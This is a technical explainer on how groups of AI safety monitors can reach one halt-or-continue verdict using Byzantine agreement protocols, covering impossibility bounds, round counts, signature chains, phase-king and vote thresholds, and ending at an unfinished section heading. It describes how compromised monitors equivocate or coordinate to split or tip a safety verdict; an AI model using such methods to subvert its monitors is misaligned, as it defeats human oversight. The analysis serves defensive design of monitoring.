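# How many rounds independent AI monitors need to agree on a shared safety verdict

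## The problem of several monitors reaching one verdict

The operator of an AI system that acts on its own, for instance by executing code or moving money, can use monitors to watch it. A *monitor* is a model, a program or a person that examines the system, or an action it proposes, and reports a *verdict* such as "halt" or "continue". A single monitor may crash, or an attacker may take it over, so a careful operator uses several. The operator needs one verdict from the whole group, even when some members stop responding or send false reports. Computer scientists have studied this problem, known as *consensus* or *Byzantine agreement*, since the late 1970s for use in aircraft computers, databases and, more recently, blockchains. Their results establish how many monitors such a group needs, how many rounds of messages it must exchange and how many messages that takes.

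Suppose seven monitors, A to G, watch an AI agent, and each has made its own assessment of whether the agent is safe. Up to two of the monitors may be compromised, and nobody knows which. They must decide together whether to halt the agent or let it continue. If some of them cut off its access to the systems they guard while others leave it in place, the agent ends up half stopped, a state nobody planned for. An operator could hand the decision to a gateway, one trusted component that counts signed votes, but the outcome would then depend entirely on that component. Without a gateway, the monitors must agree using only the messages they send each other.

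### One round of voting

The obvious method, a majority vote, can leave the monitors divided. Each monitor sends its verdict to the other six and then follows the majority of the seven votes, including its own. Suppose A, B and C judge the agent dangerous, D, E and F do not, and G is compromised. G sends "halt" to A, B and C and "continue" to D, E and F. A, B and C each count four votes to three for halting, while D, E and F each count four to three for continuing. The six uncompromised monitors follow their instructions exactly but split between opposite verdicts, even though only one monitor is compromised and the example allows two.

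Telling different monitors different things in the same round is called *equivocation*, and no voting threshold can stop it from splitting the verdict. Suppose the rule is to halt on k or more votes for halting, with k anywhere from one to seven. Whenever exactly k − 1 of the correct monitors vote to halt, G can send a vote to halt to some monitors and not to others, so that only some of them reach the threshold. Even the most cautious rule, k = 1, fails if the six correct monitors see nothing wrong and G sends a vote to halt to only three of them.

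Engineers at SRI International faced this problem while designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its processors had to agree on clock times, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. As Pease, Shostak and Lamport recall in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), the project at first "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would handle all three.

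The monitors can agree on G's vote by using a second round to tell each other what they heard from G. A to F then all know that G told three of them "halt" and three "continue", and if they all apply the same rule, such as counting a tie as "halt", they assign G the same vote. If F is also compromised, it can tell different monitors different things about what G said, and two rounds are no longer enough. In the worst case, the monitors need one more round than the number of failures they must tolerate.

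### Terms and assumptions

In a *round*, every monitor sends its messages, receives the messages sent to it and updates its view. There are *n* monitors, and the protocol must tolerate up to *t* failures, a limit the designer sets in advance. The number of failures that actually occur in a given run is *f*. In the vote above, *n* was 7, *t* was 2 and *f* was 1.

Monitors can fail in three ways, each more destructive than the last, which *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines. A monitor with a *crash fault* works properly until it stops for good. It may stop halfway through a round, so that B receives its last message and C does not. A monitor with an *omission fault* follows the protocol but fails to send or receive some messages. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) adds that such a monitor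 does not know that it is faulty. A monitor with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including lying, equivocating and colluding with other compromised monitors. A monitor without any fault is called *correct*, but it may still have misjudged the AI system, because the term covers only its conduct in the protocol.

A *signed message* carries a mark that only its author can produce and any monitor can check. Researchers call protocols that use signed messages "authenticated", which can be confusing because even without signatures, a receiver knows who sent it a message directly. Signatures matter when monitors relay messages, because if B reports what C said, C's signature lets A check the report without trusting B.

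The problem also requires an assumption about message delay. In a *synchronous* system, delay has a known upper bound, so if a message has not arrived by the deadline, the sender must be faulty. A *partially synchronous* system also has a bound, but either its value is unknown or it holds only after some unknown time. In an *asynchronous* system, there is no bound. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes this model as one in which an adversary can delay any message by any finite time, but every message eventually arrives. A monitor therefore cannot distinguish a crashed monitor from a slow one. Everything up to the end of the three-monitor argument below assumes synchrony, the most favourable case.

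A protocol for the seven monitors has to meet three requirements:

- *Agreement*: no two correct monitors decide different verdicts.
- *Validity*: if all correct monitors start with the same verdict, they decide that one.
- *Termination*: every correct monitor eventually decides.

Validity rules out a protocol that always answers "halt" regardless of its inputs, which would satisfy the other two conditions. Validity can also be defined in other ways, and the choice of definition affects how many monitors the group needs.

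A narrower task is *broadcast*, in which a single sender shares its vote with the other monitors. After a broadcast, all correct monitors hold the same value for that sender, and if the sender is correct, that value is the one it sent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) breaks the larger problem into broadcasts. Each general in turn broadcasts his own opinion, and all of them then apply the same rule to the same list of opinions.

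### Why three monitors cannot cope with one liar

Pease and colleagues proved that without signatures the task is impossible unless n is at least 3t + 1. The proof centers on a case with three monitors, A, B and C, one of which may be compromised. A and B have to determine C's vote.

Suppose B is compromised. C votes "halt" and tells both A and B, but B tells A that C said "continue". Since C is correct, A must record "halt".

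Suppose instead that A is compromised and C votes "continue". C sends this vote to A and B, but A reports to B that C voted "halt". In this case, B must record "continue".

Now suppose C is the compromised monitor. It tells A "halt" and B "continue", and A and B truthfully tell each other what they heard. A receives "halt" from C and a report from B that C said "continue". These are the same messages A received when B was lying, so it must again record "halt". B receives "continue" from C and a report from A that C said "halt", the same messages as when A was lying, so it must again record "continue". The two correct monitors therefore hold different values for C's vote.

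More rounds of messages do not solve the problem, and the formal proof by Pease and colleagues holds even when the number of rounds is unlimited, because a liar can keep up the pretence for as long as the others keep asking. The formal version is useful because informal arguments of this sort can be wrong. Lamport and colleagues, who retell the argument with generals and traitors, warn against trusting such reasoning because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

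The three-monitor case extends to any number of monitors by grouping them. If n is at most 3t, the monitors fit into three groups of no more than t each, and each group can take the place of A, B or C. Six monitors with two compromised are too few because they split into three pairs. Seven do not fit into three groups of two, so the running example, with 3 × 2 + 1 monitors, is exactly at the threshold.

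Agreement on everyone's inputs is no easier to get than broadcast here, because any agreement protocol yields a broadcast protocol if the sender first sends its vote to everybody and the group then runs agreement on what each member received (Katz, *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, lecture notes, 2021). Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Lamport and colleagues show that a solution for three generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another would also solve the exact problem. The bound also rules out randomised protocols that accept a small constant probability of error, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019).

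Four monitors can agree in two rounds even if one is compromised and lies. In the first round they exchange votes, and in the second each passes on what it heard. Each monitor then has three reports of each colleague's vote, one direct and two relayed. It accepts the value that at least two of the reports share, or a default if all three differ. If the colleague is correct, its direct report matches the one relayed by the other correct monitor, so the monitor accepts the true vote. If the colleague is compromised, the other three monitors are all correct and relay honestly, so they have the same three reports and accept the same value.

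### What signatures change

The three-monitor argument works only if the compromised monitor, B, can imitate a correct one. To keep A from telling the cases apart, B must send whatever a correct B would have sent after hearing "continue" from C, and over many rounds that means inventing C's messages as well. Decentralized Thoughts gives the general condition, which is that the impossibility holds against an adversary able to simulate n + t parties.

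Signatures prevent a compromised monitor from misreporting another monitor's verdict. If C signs only "halt", B has no signed "continue" to show A, so A can ignore B's claim that C voted "continue". If C is compromised and signs both verdicts, A and B show each other what they received, see the contradiction, and fall back on the same default. With signed messages, synchronous broadcast works for any number of compromised monitors. Katz requires that the attacker lack the computing power to forge signatures and that all monitors hold the same list of public keys before they start.

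Broadcast only ensures that the correct monitors agree on what each monitor said, so this does not mean that seven monitors can reach a sound joint verdict with six of them compromised. Agreement with validity as defined above requires n to exceed 2t even with perfect signatures, and Civit and colleagues give a short proof. Take four monitors with t equal to 2. Two start with "halt", two start with "continue", and all four follow the protocol. If the first pair is compromised and only pretends to have seen a danger, then all correct monitors started with "continue", and validity requires "continue". If the other pair is compromised, validity requires "halt". The monitors cannot distinguish these cases from the messages, since a compromised monitor can put a genuine signature on a false opinion.

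Above that limit, monitors can use broadcast to reach agreement. In the construction that *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) calls classical, all monitors broadcast their votes in parallel. All correct monitors then hold the same list of n values and take the most frequent one. If the five correct monitors in the running example all start with "halt", at least five of the seven values on the list are "halt".

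*External validity*, a weaker form of validity, requires only that the decision pass some test that every monitor can run. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) puts the minimum for this at n > t. External validity suits a blockchain, where anyone can check the signature on a transaction, but a monitor can seldom check in that way whether an AI agent is behaving safely.

The required group size also depends on timing. The table gives the smallest group that can tolerate two failures. Its figures follow Dwork and colleagues, except for the separate figure for signed agreement, which comes from the 2t + 1 bound just described.

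| Kind of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 5 (2t + 1) |
| Omission | no minimum | 5 (2t + 1) |
| Byzantine, signed messages | no minimum for broadcast; 5 (2t + 1) for agreement | 7 (3t + 1) |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 7 (3t + 1) | 7 (3t + 1) |

For crash and omission faults, these figures assume a weaker validity condition, which applies only if all monitors, including those that fail, start with the same verdict. Signatures do not reduce the number of monitors needed when the delay bound is uncertain. In an asynchronous system, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one monitor may crash. Seven monitors can tolerate two compromised members in either column, or three in a synchronous system with signatures.

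### Agreement is not correctness

All of these guarantees concern whether the correct monitors reach the same verdict, not whether that verdict is right. Lamport and colleagues deliberately left the second question aside. They wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they found it hard to define a bad plan precisely and settled for a robust way of combining opinions. They reasoned that if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, neither choice could be called bad.

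That reasoning is harder to accept for a safety verdict. Suppose that five of seven monitors are correct, and three of those five have noticed a real danger while two have missed it. The two compromised monitors send "continue" to everyone, so there is no equivocation to detect. The list then has four votes for continuing and three against, and all the correct monitors adopt a verdict that most of them thought wrong. This breaks no requirement, because validity does not constrain the verdict when the correct monitors disagree.

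The group can also fail when no monitor is compromised. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe reasoning models that review a request to raise a service account from read-only to write access on a production system. Each model authenticates properly, answers in time and signs one consistent message. They approve the change, and it breaches the isolation that the system was supposed to maintain. He and Yu prove that this can happen even when the protocol satisfies agreement and termination and has no Byzantine participants, because if enough participants endorse an invalid action, the protocol certifies it as it would any other. They also show that no rule based on signed votes alone can guarantee a correct decision without something more, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many reviewers make the same mistake together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*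 (2026) gives the example of a well-formed command that deletes the only usable backup. Standard consensus protocols would copy that command to every machine.

### The proposal to use this theory for AI safety

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (April 2025), John deVadoss of the Global Blockchain Business Council and Matthias Artzt of Deutsche Bank propose making AI safer by replacing a single model with 3t + 1 models. All receive the same input, each proposes an output, and a consensus protocol selects one before the system acts. The models should differ in architecture, training data and preferably vendor, so that they do not all make the same mistake. These models do the work themselves and vote on the result, whereas a monitor judges another system's work. The paper nevertheless presents the scheme as a way to spread monitoring across peers, so that no single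 monitor becomes the point of failure.

DeVadoss and Artzt claim that Byzantine fault tolerance can become "a cornerstone of AI safety in practice", and that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as most of the modules are correct. The second claim goes beyond the theory. PBFT, the protocol they mainly describe, needs more than two thirds of its participants to be correct, and it then guarantees only agreement on a common output, which may be a bad one. The paper reports no experiments. Its evidence is precedent, chiefly the Space Shuttle, which had four synchronised computers that could vote out a dissenting one, and a fifth on standby with independently written software. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that tolerating one faulty model takes four times the computation and adds the delay of the voting rounds.

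deVadoss and Artzt give an example in which five modules control a car approaching an object in the road. Four identify it as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They present this as consensus correcting an error, which it is if the object is a bag. Later in the paper they concede that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and that modules with a shared flaw could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They therefore want consensus to complement alignment work and testing, which is more defensible than calling it a cornerstone.

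The classical proofs concern deterministic programs that carry out a protocol exactly as written, whereas a language model's replies vary from run to run and with the wording of the prompt. The analogy with the Shuttle leaves out this difference. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), an experimental study of language-model agents, starts from the observation that it is unclear how far the proofs' guarantees apply to them.

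## Why the worst case takes one round more than the number of possible failures

Assume for now that the monitors work in a synchronous system and make no random choices, so that each monitor's messages and final verdict depend only on its own assessment and the messages it has received. If up to t monitors may fail, every protocol that guarantees agreement has at least one run that takes t + 1 rounds or more. The seven monitors, with two possible failures, therefore need three rounds in the worst case. This holds even if failing monitors only crash and never send false messages. As long as at least two monitors are sure to survive, the minimum does not depend on the size of the group, so a hundred monitors with two possible failures also need three rounds. But if an operator wants to tolerate failures in a fixed share of the group, larger groups need more rounds. A hundred monitors built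 to withstand 33 failures need 34.

### One round is too few if one monitor may crash

Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that the seven monitors could always agree on a verdict after one round, even if one crashes. Take a run in which all seven judge the agent dangerous and none crashes. Validity requires the verdict to be "halt". We change this run in small steps until all seven monitors report "continue", and show at each step that the verdict cannot have changed.

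In the first altered run, A crashes partway through the round, after sending its vote to everyone except B. B notices that A's message is missing, but C receives exactly what it received before, so it still decides "halt". Correct monitors must agree, so the others decide "halt" too. In the next run, A crashes before sending to C as well. C notices the missing message, but B receives the same messages as in the previous run, so the verdict again stays the same. After six such steps, A sends nothing to anyone.

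At this point A sends no messages, so its assessment can change from "halt" to "continue" without affecting what B to G receive. Six more steps restore A's messages, one recipient at a time, but the messages now read "continue". A is then a correct monitor whose assessment is "continue", and the verdict is still "halt".

These thirteen steps flip one vote. Repeating them for monitors B to G brings the total to 91 steps and ends in a run where all seven monitors vote "continue" and none crashes. Because no step changes the verdict, it would still have to be "halt" in that run, but validity requires "continue". Every run in the chain has at most one crash, which the assumptions allow, so no protocol can work in one round.

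The argument uses validity only at the two ends of the chain. Aspnes points out in *Synchronous agreement*, a chapter of his lecture notes, that the argument works for any protocol that has two failure-free runs with different verdicts. A protocol could avoid the bound only by giving the same verdict whenever nothing fails, which would make it useless as a monitor.

### Each further round costs the adversary another crash

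If the monitors have two rounds and up to two can crash, dropping A's first message to B is no longer harmless, because B can use the second round to tell the others that it heard nothing from A. The adversary, an imagined opponent who chooses which monitors fail and when, can prevent this by using its second crash on B.

The last round works as before. If a message goes missing in round two, only its recipient notices, and no time remains to tell anyone. The adversary can therefore silence one monitor in round two, message by message, without changing the verdict, and the same steps in reverse lead back to a run in which that monitor sends everything. (The steps compare different possible runs. Nobody recovers from a crash within a run.) This makes it possible to remove A's first-round messages as well:

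1. Silence A in round two, so that A now crashes straight after sending its first-round messages.
2. Silence B in round two.
3. Remove A's first-round message to B. Only B could notice, and B no longer sends anything.
4. Restore B's second-round messages one at a time. They now report that A was silent, but each change is visible to only one recipient.

No step changes the verdict. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for C to G leaves A silent from the start, so its vote can flip. Reversing those steps then restores its messages. Once all seven votes have flipped this way, every monitor votes "continue" but the verdict is still "halt", so two rounds are too few to handle two crashes.

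The argument fails with three rounds. To hide the loss of A's first message, the adversary must crash B in round two. But if B's message to C is dropped in that round, C can report that it is missing in round three, so the adversary would have to crash C too, and it is limited to two crashes. In general, t crashes are enough to defeat any protocol with t rounds, but some protocols with t + 1 rounds can withstand them.

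Besides the crashed monitors and the one recipient that sees a difference, each step needs a correct monitor that doesn't see one, so the bound requires n to be at least t + 2. Aspnes notes that t rounds are enough with only t + 1 monitors, because either fewer than t monitors crash, which t rounds can handle, or only one monitor survives and has no other monitor to disagree with.

Aguilera and Toueg (1999), in *A Simple Bivalency Proof that t-Resilient Consensus Requires t + 1 Rounds*, gave a shorter proof that works forwards through the rounds, also presented in Decentralized Thoughts (2019). The proof can be read as a plan of attack in which an adversary tries to keep the outcome open, meaning that its choice of crashes can still bring about either verdict. Some combination of initial votes leaves the outcome open before any message is sent. The adversary can then keep it open for another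 round with at most one more crash. If it could not, in the main case the verdict would depend on whether a single message, say from D to F, arrived before D crashed. The adversary could then crash F at the start of the next round, before F passed anything on. The survivors would have to decide differently depending on whether the message had arrived, which is impossible because they could not tell. The outcome can therefore stay open until the end of round t − 1, and a final crash in round t prevents the monitors from safely deciding in that round.

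To cause the longest delay, the adversary must spread its failures out, one per round. If both failing monitors crash in round one, it cannot disrupt round two. The theorem shows only that a long run exists, not how likely it is. Runs with fewer failures can often end sooner, and coin tosses can make long runs unlikely but not impossible.

### Who proved the bound, and why signatures do not lower it

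Fischer and Lynch (1982) first proved the bound, for Byzantine faults without signatures, in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency*. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) recalls that when she first read the work of Lamport and his coauthors, she thought their algorithms took too long and that a faster one must exist. She and Fischer spent several days alternating between designing faster algorithms and trying to prove that none existed. Each algorithm failed on some counterexample, and they eventually generalized one of these counterexamples into a proof.

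Fischer and Lynch also used a chain argument. With two faulty monitors and two rounds, each monitor can arrange everything it has heard in a table of who reported what about whom. A table filled with "halt" forces the verdict "halt", and one filled with "continue" forces "continue". Fischer and Lynch changed the "halt" table into the "continue" table one entry at a time. For each pair of neighbouring tables, they found a run with at most two faulty monitors in which one correct monitor sees one table and another correct monitor sees the other. These two monitors must agree, so all the tables lead to the same verdict, which contradicts the requirement that the first and last tables lead to different ones.

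Signatures limit how faulty monitors can lie, but they do not lower the bound. Dolev and Strong (1982) proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that it holds for any kind of message, signed or not, even if the faulty monitors only fail to pass messages on. The failing monitors in the crash proof above never say anything false, so there is nothing for a signature to expose. Dolev and Strong published a full account as *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (1983). According to Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982) in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication*, DeMillo and colleagues independently extended the result. Lynch recounts that the crash version circulated in several unpublished notes before Dwork and Moses wrote it up.

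Monitors can finish faster if they accept a weaker guarantee. Dolev and Strong mention "crusader agreement", a kind of broadcast in which some correct monitors may conclude that the sender is faulty while the rest accept a common value from it. Two rounds are enough for this, whatever t is. But the monitors could then hold different lists of votes and might reach opposite verdicts.

Each failure the design must tolerate adds a round, so an operator in a hurry may also be tempted to choose a small t. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues observe that if more than t monitors fail, the correct ones may disagree without any of them detecting it. They attribute this to Byzantine faults in general rather than to a flaw in their algorithm, because a correct monitor often cannot tell whether the evidence against another monitor is true or was fabricated by faulty ones.

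### Crashes: relaying everything for t + 1 rounds

If monitors can fail only by crashing, a simple protocol meets the bound. Aspnes, who credits it to Dolev and Strong, calls it flooding. Each monitor starts with a list containing only its own name and vote. In every round, it sends its whole list to everyone and adds any new names and votes it receives. After t + 1 rounds, each monitor applies the same fixed rule to its list, such as taking the majority.

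At most t monitors crash, and there are t + 1 rounds, so in at least one round no monitor crashes. In that round, every monitor still running receives the lists of all the others, so they all end up with the same combined list. Later rounds cannot add to this list, because no monitor still running has a vote that isn't already on it.

If two monitors can crash, two rounds may not be enough for the rest to agree. Suppose only A has noticed a danger, and one vote to halt is enough to halt the agent. A crashes in round one after reaching only B, and B crashes in round two after reaching only C. If the monitors decided after round two, C would decide to halt the agent, but D to G, which haven't received A's vote, would let it continue. In round three, C passes the vote on. The adversary has used both its crashes and can't stop C, so all five survivors decide to halt.

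Flooding relies on trusting second-hand reports, so one compromised monitor can break it. Signatures alone do not fix this. Aspnes describes how a compromised monitor can withhold a genuine, validly signed vote until the last round and then send it to only some of the others. The monitors that receive it have no time left to share it.

### Compromised monitors with signatures: the Dolev–Strong protocol

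Dolev and Strong dealt with late messages by requiring more signatures the later a vote arrives. A vote that arrives in round k counts only if it carries a *signature chain*, which consists of signatures from k different monitors, starting with the original sender's. Whether a message is valid therefore depends on its content and on "the time it is received" (Decentralized Thoughts).

The protocol broadcasts one sender's vote as follows:

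1. In round one, the sender signs its vote and sends it to everyone.
2. A monitor that receives a value in round k accepts it if the chain has k valid signatures from different monitors, the sender's first and its own not among them.
3. If any rounds remain, the monitor adds its own signature to each newly accepted value and sends it to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two values, since two different values with the sender's signature already prove that the sender is faulty.
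4. After t + 1 rounds, a monitor that has accepted exactly one value records it as the sender's vote. If it has accepted none, or more than one, it records a default on which the group agreed beforehand.

In this example, the protocol has three rounds, G is the sender, and G and F are compromised and working together. G sends nothing in round one, trying to reveal its vote so late that only A learns of it.

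If F and G wait until round three, F can send A the vote "halt" with G's signature and its own. A needs three signatures in round three and sees only two, so it ignores the message. F and G cannot get a third signature without showing the vote to a correct monitor in time. A to E therefore accept no value from G, and all record the default.

If the two act in round two instead, A receives "halt" with two signatures and accepts it. A still has a round left, so it adds its own signature and sends the vote to everyone in round three. B to E then receive a chain with three signatures and accept it too, so all five correct monitors record "halt". If G also got a signed "continue" to E in round two in the same way, E would pass that vote on as well, and all five would hold both values and record the default.

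The general proof has the same two cases. If a correct monitor accepts a value before the last round, it adds its signature and sends the value to everyone, so the other correct monitors accept it too. If it accepts a value in the last round, that value carries t + 1 signatures. At most t of the signers are compromised, so at least one is correct and has already sent the value to everyone. A correct sender signs only its true vote, and nobody can forge its signature on another, so every correct monitor records that vote.

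Lamport, Shostak and Pease had already described a very similar protocol for signed messages. According to Decentralized Thoughts, their description does not explicitly rule out short chains that arrive late, and the guarantee depends on rejecting them. Their version uses time-outs, or notices that no message will follow, to determine when a monitor has received everything.

Whether a monitor accepts a chain depends on when the chain arrives, and the monitor cannot prove the arrival time to anyone who was not taking part. An operator who later reads the chains in a log therefore cannot tell an accepted chain from one rejected for arriving too late. Decentralized Thoughts notes that for this reason the protocol does not serve passive or offline clients if half or more of the participants may be compromised. In the running example, the operator could instead ask the monitors for the result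 and believe any answer that at least three of them give, since at most two will give a false one.

### Compromised monitors without signatures: oral messages

Without signatures, a monitor can check a relayed report only by comparing it with other reports. Lamport and colleagues turned this idea into a recursive algorithm called "oral messages". It works with as few as 3t + 1 monitors and takes t + 1 rounds, both the minimum possible.

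When t = 0, the sender sends its vote and every other monitor accepts the vote it receives. When t is larger, the sender sends its vote to every other monitor. Each recipient then relays what it heard to the other recipients by acting as the sender in a smaller broadcast, which excludes the original sender and tolerates t − 1 failures. Each monitor then takes the majority of the value it received directly and the values it obtained from the smaller broadcasts. Monitors use a default value for a missing message or a tie.

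For seven monitors with G as the sender, this takes three rounds:

- In round one, G sends its vote to A to F.
- In round two, each of the six tells the other five what it heard from G.
- In round three, each passes on what it heard in round two. C might tell A, "B told me that G said halt."

A then determines what B heard from G by taking the majority of five values, B's own statement and the reports from C, D, E and F of what B told them. It does the same for C, D, E and F. A now has six values for G's vote, one directly from G and five from these majorities, and takes the majority of the six.

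If G is correct and says "halt", up to two of A to F may be lying. Suppose these are E and F. When A works out what B heard, it has truthful reports from B, C and D and possibly false ones from E and F, so the majority is correct by at least three to two. A gets the right values for C and D in the same way. Including the value it heard directly from G, A then has at least four "halt" values out of six, so it records "halt".

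If G is compromised, at most one of A to F can also be a liar. The smaller broadcasts among these six monitors therefore need to tolerate only one liar, for which four monitors would be enough. All correct monitors then obtain the same six values, whatever G told each of them, and so compute the same majority. The recursion works because excluding a compromised sender leaves one fewer failure to tolerate.

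The drawback is the number of reports. One broadcast among seven monitors takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 reports, which a computer can handle easily. With 31 monitors and ten possible failures, the last round alone would take 30 × 29 × … × 20 reports, or about two million billion. Researchers therefore looked for protocols whose messages grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of n.

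### Fewer messages, but more rounds

Dolev and Strong's 1982 paper contains the first such protocol without signatures for n greater than 3t. In a signature chain, signatures prevent relays from inventing values and prove that a value has been passing from monitor to monitor since the early rounds. Counting supporters can serve both purposes. If t + 1 monitors support a statement, at least one of them is correct. If 2t + 1 support it, at least t + 1 of them are correct, so every other correct monitor will hear from enough supporters to take the statement seriously. The protocol needed 4t + 4 rounds, or twelve for two failures. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues used the same two thresholds to reduce this to 2t + 3 rounds, or seven.

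The *phase-king* protocol of Berman, Garay and Perry is easier to follow. In the form given by Abraham and Lewis-Pye (2022), in *Phase-King through the lens of Gradecast*, it also works whenever n is at least 3t + 1 and takes 3(t + 1) rounds, which makes nine for the running example. It reaches agreement directly, without broadcasting each vote separately. The protocol has t + 1 phases of three rounds, and in each phase a different monitor serves as "king". Each phase runs like this for seven monitors, with each monitor counting its own messages too:

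1. Every monitor sends its current verdict to all.
2. A monitor that received the same verdict from at least five monitors sends that verdict to all again. If five of these second messages agree, a monitor adopts that verdict and holds it firmly. If only three or four agree, it adopts the verdict but does not hold it firmly. With fewer than three, it keeps the verdict it had.
3. The king sends its verdict to all. Monitors with a firm verdict ignore the king, and the others adopt what it sent.

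Two correct monitors never send opposite verdicts in the second round. For that to happen, one would need five messages for "halt" and the other five for "continue". Any two groups of five out of seven monitors share at least three members, and at least one of those three is correct and sent everyone the same verdict. If a correct monitor holds "halt" firmly, at least three of the five second-round messages it saw for "halt" came from correct monitors. Those three also sent "halt" to everyone else, including the king, and the two compromised monitors cannot produce three messages for "continue". A correct king therefore already has the verdict "halt" and sends it. If no correct monitor has a firm verdict, they all adopt the king's. In both cases, all correct monitors agree at the end of a phase with a correct king.

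Suppose the kings are A, B and C, in that order, and A and B are compromised. Each can send "halt" to some monitors and "continue" to others during its turn as king, so together they can keep the group divided for six rounds. The adversary has no third monitor, so C is correct and brings the group to agreement in round nine. If C had served first, A and B could not have undone the agreement, because once all five correct monitors send the same verdict, each of them treats it as firm and ignores every later king. The same reasoning gives validity, since no king has any influence if the correct monitors agree from the start.

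*Consensus*, a textbook chapter from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, presents a version of phase-king for two possible verdicts in which correct monitors send only single bits. It notes that phase-king takes at most three times the minimum number of rounds. The Indian Statistical Institute's *Phase-King Algorithm* describes a simpler version with two rounds per phase, which works only if fewer than a quarter of the monitors can fail. Tolerating two failures would then require nine monitors and take six rounds.

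### Garay and Moses: t + 1 rounds without the explosion of messages

For years, a protocol without signatures could have any two of three properties, but not all three: the minimum number of monitors, the minimum number of rounds, and messages of manageable size. Berman and Garay came close with a protocol that used t + 1 rounds and messages of polynomial size but needed more than 4t monitors. Garay and Moses (1998) achieved all three in *Fully Polynomial Byzantine Agreement for N-Greater-Than-3t Processors in t+1 Rounds*. With their protocol, seven monitors can agree in three rounds even if two of them lie.

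*Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (Abraham and Dolev, 2015) explains the ideas behind this protocol. As in the oral messages algorithm, each monitor records who reported what about whom, and these records branch further every round. To save messages, the monitors stop exploring a branch once its value is settled, and they ignore any monitor they have caught lying. A compromised monitor can keep branches open only by misbehaving, which exposes it within a few rounds. If few monitors misbehave, the group settles quickly. If many do, a background vote detects how many have been exposed and ends the protocol early. The adversary can prolong a run only by letting about one compromised monitor be exposed per round, and at that pace the records stay small.

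The problem is hard for n just above 3t because a liar can add branches in one round and avoid exposure until two rounds later. Garay and Moses had to prevent it from multiplying the branches further in the meantime. Their protocol handles only two possible verdicts, which is enough for "halt" and "continue". Monitors can decide one verdict only in even-numbered rounds and the other only in odd-numbered rounds. Abraham and Dolev later removed the restriction to two values.

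| Protocol | Failures | Monitors needed for t = 2 | Rounds | Rounds for t = 2 | Growth of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Crashes | no minimum | t + 1 | 3 | polynomial |
| Signature chains | Byzantine, signed | no minimum for broadcast | t + 1 | 3 | polynomial |
| Oral messages | Byzantine, unsigned | 7 | t + 1 | 3 | exponential |
| Dolev and colleagues | Byzantine, unsigned | 7 | 2t + 3 | 7 | polynomial |
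| Phase-king | Byzantine, unsigned | 7 | 3(t + 1) | 9 | polynomial |
| Phase-king, shorter phases | Byzantine, unsigned | 9 | 2(t + 1) | 6 | polynomial |
| Garay and Moses | Byzantine, unsigned | 7 | t + 1 | 3 | polynomial |

With only seven monitors, the exponential growth in oral messages hardly matters, and signature chains are even simpler if the monitors can sign. The more elaborate unsigned protocols are worth their added complexity in larger groups.

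### From a shared list to one verdict

Signature chains and oral messages let the monitors agree on what one sender said. To reach a joint verdict, the seven monitors broadcast their votes in parallel and bundle the messages. This takes no more rounds than a single broadcast, so after three rounds every correct monitor holds the same list of seven votes. If the group uses phase-king to build the list, each sender first announces its vote and the monitors then agree on what they received. As the Max Planck Institute's chapter explains, this adds one round, for a total of ten in the running example.

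The monitors then apply the same rule to the same list. G's vote is the same on every correct monitor's list, so a threshold can no longer lead them to different verdicts. The only remaining choice is which rule gives the best verdict.

With up to two compromised monitors, "halt if at least three say halt" guarantees that the agent never stops unless at least one uncompromised monitor said it should. It also guarantees that the agent does stop whenever three uncompromised monitors say so. If only one or two of them say "halt", the compromised monitors can tip the verdict either way. Other thresholds shift these limits:

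| Halt if at least this many say "halt" | Correct "halt" votes that ensure a halt | Fewest correct "halt" votes with which a halt is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 (majority) | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | impossible to ensure | 4 |

Only thresholds from three to five satisfy validity. With a threshold of one or two, the compromised monitors can halt an agent that all five correct monitors consider safe. With six or seven, they can keep an agent running that all five consider dangerous. In general, the threshold must be from t + 1 to n − t.

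The choice within that range can change the verdict. In the earlier example, majority voting let a dangerous agent continue although three of the five correct monitors had voted to halt it. A threshold of three halts the agent on the same list of votes. But it also lets one correct monitor's false alarm, backed by two compromised monitors, halt a harmless agent. If missing a danger is worse than halting an agent unnecessarily, three is the better threshold.

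The default vote also affects the result. If the monitors record "halt" for a sender that stays silent or contradicts itself, two crashed monitors count as two of the three votes needed to stop the agent, so one alarm from the remaining five is enough. If they record "continue", three of the five must raise the alarm. Lamport and colleagues chose "retreat" as the default for their generals.

The rule can give more weight to the vote of a monitor that specialises in a certain kind of danger, though an attacker who compromises that monitor would gain the extra weight. But the rule must be a fixed calculation that always gives the same result for the same list. If each monitor instead asked a language model to decide from the seven votes, two correct monitors could reach opposite verdicts from identical lists, and the three rounds of messages would not have produced agreement.

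## Finishing sooner when few monitors fail or the suspects are known

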